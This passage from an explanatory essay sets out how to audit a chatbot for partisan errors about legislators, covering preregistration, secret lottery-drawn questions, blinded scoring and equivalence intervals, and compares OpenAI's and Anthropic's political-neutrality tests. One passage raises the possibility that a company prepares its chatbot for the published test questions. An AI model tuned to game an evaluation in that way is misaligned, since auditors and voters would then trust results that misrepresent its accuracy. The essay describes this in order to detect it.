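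A tester's politics also matter less when the test materials are public. A liberal reader who distrusts Just Facts can read its questions, leave out any that seem unfair and recalculate the scores.

AI companies also profit from good results on their own neutrality tests, and they choose the questions. Brookings notes that OpenAI gave outsiders no way to reproduce its test and little detail on how it developed its 500 prompts. Just Facts' study is easier to check in these respects.

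## Designing an audit that opposing parties can accept

When an audit goes against a party, its supporters can say that the auditor chose the politicians selectively, slanted the questions, scored the answers unfairly or hid inconvenient results. An auditor can make these objections much harder to sustain by letting both parties help make the decisions before anyone knows whom the results will favor. None of the audits described so far did all of this, but most parts of the design have been tried somewhere.

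### A protocol for one legislature

Suppose a legislature has 100 members, 60 from party A and 40 from party B, and the auditor wants to test one chatbot.

1. Each party's leaders nominate three people, and the six nominees choose a chair together. A funder with no ties to either party or to the AI company pays for the work. Neither party can then say that its opponents ran the audit.

2. The auditor includes all 100 members, so nobody can object to the choice of politicians. The nominees also agree on a list of factions before the test.

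3. Each party's nominees write 30 questions with a blank for the name, such as "Has ___ ever been the subject of an ethics investigation?" The auditor asks every question it uses about all 100 members, so a question meant to embarrass one party also applies to the other. Each side can strike five of the other's questions and have them replaced, for instance because no record exists to check the answers.

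4. The nominees sign a plan and post it in a public registry that records the date and preserves the original version. This is *preregistration*. The plan states the hypotheses, what counts as an error, which adjustments the auditor will make and the smallest gap that matters. The auditor then can't pick a definition after seeing which party it helps. Any trial run uses former members, so that nobody sees the real answers early.

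5. The plan includes five questions from each party as examples. A custodian keeps the other 50 secret and publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word. On the day of the test, a public lottery draws ten secret questions from each party. The company can't prepare its chatbot for them, and a party can't plant web pages with convenient answers to the questions it knows will come up.

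6. The auditor puts the 30 questions about each member, 3,000 in all, to the consumer app in shuffled order and records the version and time. This deals with the complaints that the auditor tested the wrong product or that an update caused the gap. The accounts need care too. The Algorithms+Elections Project notes that chatbots can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off, so the auditor should spread each party's questions evenly across accounts.

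7. Scorers don't see names or parties where the auditor can hide them. One researcher finds the relevant records and replaces the name with "Member 47" in both the records and the chatbot's answer. A scorer then compares the two.

8. Two raters from each party score the same 600 answers, half about each party. Their scores show how often the main scorer errs about each party, which the auditor needs to correct the error rates, and whether the raters' own politics affect their judgment.

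9. The auditor publishes every prompt, answer and score, including failed requests, so nobody can say that the auditor hid some results. The 30 secret questions that the lottery didn't draw stay sealed for the next audit.

Questions can be slanted even when both parties write them, because each party has a reason to choose ones the chatbot will get wrong about its own members. Those errors would support a complaint. For example, a party with many newcomers might ask about early careers. The auditor should therefore report the gap in error rates between the parties separately for each party's questions. If the chatbot makes more errors about party A even on party B's questions, party B can hardly attribute the gap to the questions.

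The company can see the secret questions as soon as the test starts, so the auditor should finish within a day or so. The auditor can also compare the chatbot's scores on the published and secret questions. If it does much better on the published ones, and they aren't easier, the company may have prepared for them.

Some evidence suggests that labels influence raters. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people use one of six models after reading a page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it. People's ratings still reflected the description after they used the model. A politician's party could plausibly have a similar effect, although the study didn't test that. An auditor comparing several chatbots should hide the chatbots' names from the scorers too.

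Blinding will sometimes fail because a phrase like "the first woman to lead her party" identifies the person. Asking scorers to guess the party after each answer would show how often that happens.

Replacing human scorers with AI wouldn't remove political bias, especially in measuring sentiment. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently labeled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content.

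Even with blinding, raters from the two parties may disagree. If party A's raters find that 9% of answers about party A and 6% of those about party B are false, while party B's raters find 7% and 8%, the direction of the gap depends on who is scoring. The raters should review the evidence together for the answers they disagree on, and the auditor should then calculate the results twice, counting the answers still in dispute first as true and then as false.

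### Agreeing on what would change each side's mind

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together and state in advance which results would count against their own position. An early precedent concerned whether people perform better when they help set their own goals at work. Miriam Erez had found that they do, while Gary Latham had found that goals set by a manager work just as well. They designed a series of experiments to find out why their results differed, with Edwin Locke, a colleague they both trusted, as mediator. *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (Latham, Erez and Locke, 1988) reports that the results differed mainly because Erez had assigned goals curtly, while Latham had explained the reasons for them. Both had reported their results accurately without realizing how much that detail mattered.

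If a conservative group and a progressive group each find that a chatbot makes more errors about their own side's politicians, their results might differ because they worded their questions or treated refusals differently. They could find out by scoring the chatbot's answers to both sets of questions with both methods.

Other collaborations don't settle the dispute. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested two rival theories of consciousness in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions beforehand, and neutral laboratories recorded the brain activity of 256 people. Some predictions of each theory failed, but supporters on both sides continued to defend their theories. The collaboration still produced a public record of what each side had predicted, which made it harder to explain the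 failures away.

For the audit of the legislature, the nominees would sign a list of possible results and the conclusion they would accept from each. The list has to include a small gap with a wide margin of error, because people misread that result most often.

### Showing that a gap is small

Suppose the chatbot gives false answers to 126 of 1,800 questions about party A (7%) and 72 of 1,200 about party B (6%). The gap is 1 percentage point, and its 90% interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, is

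$$1.0 \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{7 \times 93}{1800} + \frac{6 \times 94}{1200}} = 1.0 \pm 1.5$$

or −0.5 to 2.5 points. (This applies only to current members, since a claim about the parties' politicians in general would need a larger sample.) The interval includes zero, so the company could accurately announce that the audit found "no significant difference". But it also includes gaps of up to 2.5 points. If the nominees had agreed that a gap of 2 points matters, the audit has not ruled one out.

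An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap and checks whether the data contradict that. A very small audit will therefore usually find "no significant difference", even if the chatbot is biased. *Equivalence testing* instead assumes the gap is at least 2 points in one direction or the other, and the data must contradict that before the audit can conclude the gap is smaller. This takes two tests, one against a gap of +2 and one against −2, each with a 5% risk of a false conclusion. Both succeed when the whole 90% interval lies between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end.

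| 90% interval for the gap (A minus B) | What both parties agree to conclude |
|---|---|
| −1.2 to 1.8 | The error rates are equal to within 2 points |
| 0.25 to 1.75 | The chatbot makes more errors about party A, but the gap is under 2 points |
| −0.5 to 2.5 | The audit can't settle the question |
| 2.5 to 5.5 | The chatbot makes more errors about party A, and the gap is over 2 points |

An auditor who got the third result could ask four times as many questions about each member, which would halve the width of the interval. If the gap stayed at 1 point, the audit would then have the result in the second row. That would disappoint both sides, because the gap would be real but smaller than the minimum they had agreed would matter.

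No statistical method can determine how large a gap has to be before it matters. A gap of 2 percentage points means one extra false answer in every 50 questions. The party with the complaint might want a limit of 1 point, and the company might want 3. If the nominees can't agree, they can register both limits and report a verdict for each. Testing against a stricter limit also requires many more answers.

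### Reporting all the reasonable analyses

Preregistration prevents an auditor from choosing an analysis because of its result, but the planned analysis may still be only one of many reasonable ones. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. A reader who saw only one team's report couldn't have known how much the result depended on that team's choices.

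For the legislature, the auditor could count unverifiable claims as true, count them as false or leave them out. The auditor could calculate errors per answer or per claim, include or exclude refusals, and adjust for coverage by page views, by news articles or not at all. These options give 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 analyses, all of which a computer can run in minutes.

Suppose the gap ranges from −0.3 to 2.4 points across the 36 analyses and is above zero in 33 of them. If the largest gaps all come from counting unverifiable claims as false, the two parties can check those claims more thoroughly instead of arguing about the whole audit. Those 33 results aren't independent evidence, because they all use the same answers. The nominees should agree on the list of analyses in advance, since either side could otherwise add dozens of variations that help its case. The plan still has to name one analysis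 as the test of the main hypothesis.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's neutrality tests

AI companies already test their models for political neutrality, and an auditor could borrow parts of their methods. The best-known tests are in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025).

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
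|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 on 100 topics, from liberal to conservative and from neutral to emotionally charged | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, each pair making opposing requests |
| What the grader looks for | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving personal opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Equally helpful answers to both requests, mention of opposing views, refusals |
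| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Results | Bias scores from 0 (none) to 1, with GPT-5 models about 30% lower than earlier ones | 97% even-handed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5, 66% for Llama 4 |

Neither test checks whether statements about politicians are true. A pair of prompts in Anthropic's test might ask for one essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another defending Republican policy. If both essays were equally detailed and persuasive, the pair could pass even if one essay contained an invented quotation from a senator. OpenAI's test could also miss the invented quotation, because factual error is not one of its five categories. OpenAI's test also excludes behavior tied to web search, which many answers about current politicians depend on.

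OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and computer code. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of US conversations in the Claude app touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share were the same for ChatGPT's responses, OpenAI's upper limit would be about one in 575 political responses, which is still rare but much more common than 0.01% suggests.

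Anthropic's even-handedness scores have risen since 2025. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without the app's instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that three Claude 5.5 models scored 99% in October. The site, which is run by software, also tested two Claude models on 36 prompt pairs of its own, and a grader from outside Anthropic judged them even-handed on 34 to 36. This is only a weak check, because a score of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 82% to 98%.

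The same system card shows why a better neutrality score is weak evidence of fewer errors. Mythos 5.1 was more even-handed than Mythos 5, but on factual questions without search it declined less often and gave more incorrect answers as well as more correct ones.

In April, Anthropic tested Claude models with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, including questions about candidates. It found that the models searched the web 92% to 95% of the time, but it didn't report whether their answers were correct.

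OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers readers to the 2025 test and gives no new scores.

Both companies used their own models as graders, but Anthropic also checked its results with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. The models were more consistent than the human graders but not necessarily more accurate, because two models can share a bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders were applying different ideas of even-handedness, so an audit needs written definitions with examples.

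Anthropic's prompts and grading instructions are public, so a skeptic can rerun the test with another grader. OpenAI's range of wordings is also worth copying. An audit could ask about each politician in neutral, friendly and hostile terms, and use the same terms for both parties.

### Ratings by Republicans and Democrats

A 2025 study by Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth had members of the public judge the slant of AI models' answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared anonymized answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 evaluations.

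Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. Republicans perceived a stronger slant, so an audit that used raters from only one party would have measured a different amount. But the finding is difficult to dismiss as a Republican grievance, because Democrats also saw a slant toward their own side.

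These ratings measure how answers look to readers, and Hall acknowledges that people may see a correct answer as slanted and a wrong one as neutral. The study also can't produce an error rate for any politician. Its questions were about policies, and one of them, whether the United States should keep the death penalty, has no correct answer.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that companies shouldn't grade themselves, partly because models' ratings of slant often differ from people's. Two methods gave very different results for Grok. Anthropic's test put Grok 4 near the top for even-handedness, but in Hall's most recent ratings, from late summer 2025, the public judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Both results could be right, because a model can help both sides equally when asked to argue a case and still take a side when asked a direct question. Neither method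 measures factual accuracy.

### A one-page report

The template below uses invented results for the legislature. The page should also state the chatbot's version, the dates and settings, the smallest gap that matters (2 points here) and where to find the registered plan. All gaps except the one for sentiment are in percentage points.

| | Party A | Party B | Gap (A minus B) and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
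| Questions asked | 1,800 | 1,200 | |
| False answers (raw gap) | 7.0% | 6.0% | 1.0 (−0.5 to 2.5) |
| Adjusted for coverage, office and seniority | | | 0.2 (−1.5 to 1.9) |
| Lowest and highest of 36 analyses | | | −0.3 and 2.4 |
| False answers to party A's questions | 8.0% | 5.5% | 2.5 (0.4 to 4.6) |
| False answers to party B's questions | 6.0% | 6.5% | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
| Refusals | 10.0% | 13.0% | −3.0 (−5.0 to −1.0) |
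| False, out of questions answered | 7.8% | 6.9% | 0.9 (−0.8 to 2.6) |
| Serious, moderate and minor errors | 9, 36, 81 | 4, 20, 48 | Serious only: 0.2 (−0.2 to 0.6) |
| False answers that harm the politician | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 (0.1 to 1.9) |
| Sentiment in name swaps (−1 to +1) | −0.04 | 0.02 | −0.06 (−0.10 to −0.02) |
| False answers, main wing | 5.5% | 5.7% | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.5) |
| False answers, insurgent wing | 10.0% | 7.0% | 3.0 (−0.2 to 6.2) |

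The audit doesn't establish whether users see equally many errors about both parties, because the interval for the raw gap extends past 2 points. It does show that the chatbot's accuracy differs by no more than 2 points between the parties for members with similar coverage, office and seniority. Party A's insurgents have the best grounds for complaint, since the chatbot is wrong about them nearly twice as often as about their colleagues.

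Party A could still quote only the row for errors on its own questions, and party B only the row for refusals. With about a dozen intervals, one could easily exclude zero by chance, so only the row that tests the main hypothesis should decide the verdict. Publishing the rows together at least lets a journalist who receives one figure from a press office see the others.

### What no design can fix

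Raters may never agree on some claims, such as whether a senator "voted to cut" a program whose budget grew more slowly than planned. The auditor can leave such claims out of the error rate, but a chatbot's partisan errors may be concentrated in them. An audit limited to facts that both parties accept could find no gap and miss the errors that matter most to voters.

Auditors can't fully explain a gap in error rates while companies keep their training data secret. Companies could let an outside inspector search the data under a confidentiality agreement, but the opposing parties would then have to trust the inspector.

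The results will go out of date quickly. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Nominating six people, agreeing on questions and registering a plan could take months. Rerunning the test on a new model with questions held in reserve would be much faster, but the auditor will eventually run out of them.

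Finally, a party can refuse to take part, or its leaders can disown its nominees if they dislike the result. The auditor could replace absent nominees with researchers or former officials from that party, although its supporters might not accept them. Many people will also hear about the result only from politicians they already trust. A party that signed the plan can still reject the outcome, but it would have to explain why it accepted the questions, the definition of an error and the 2-point limit before it saw the answers.
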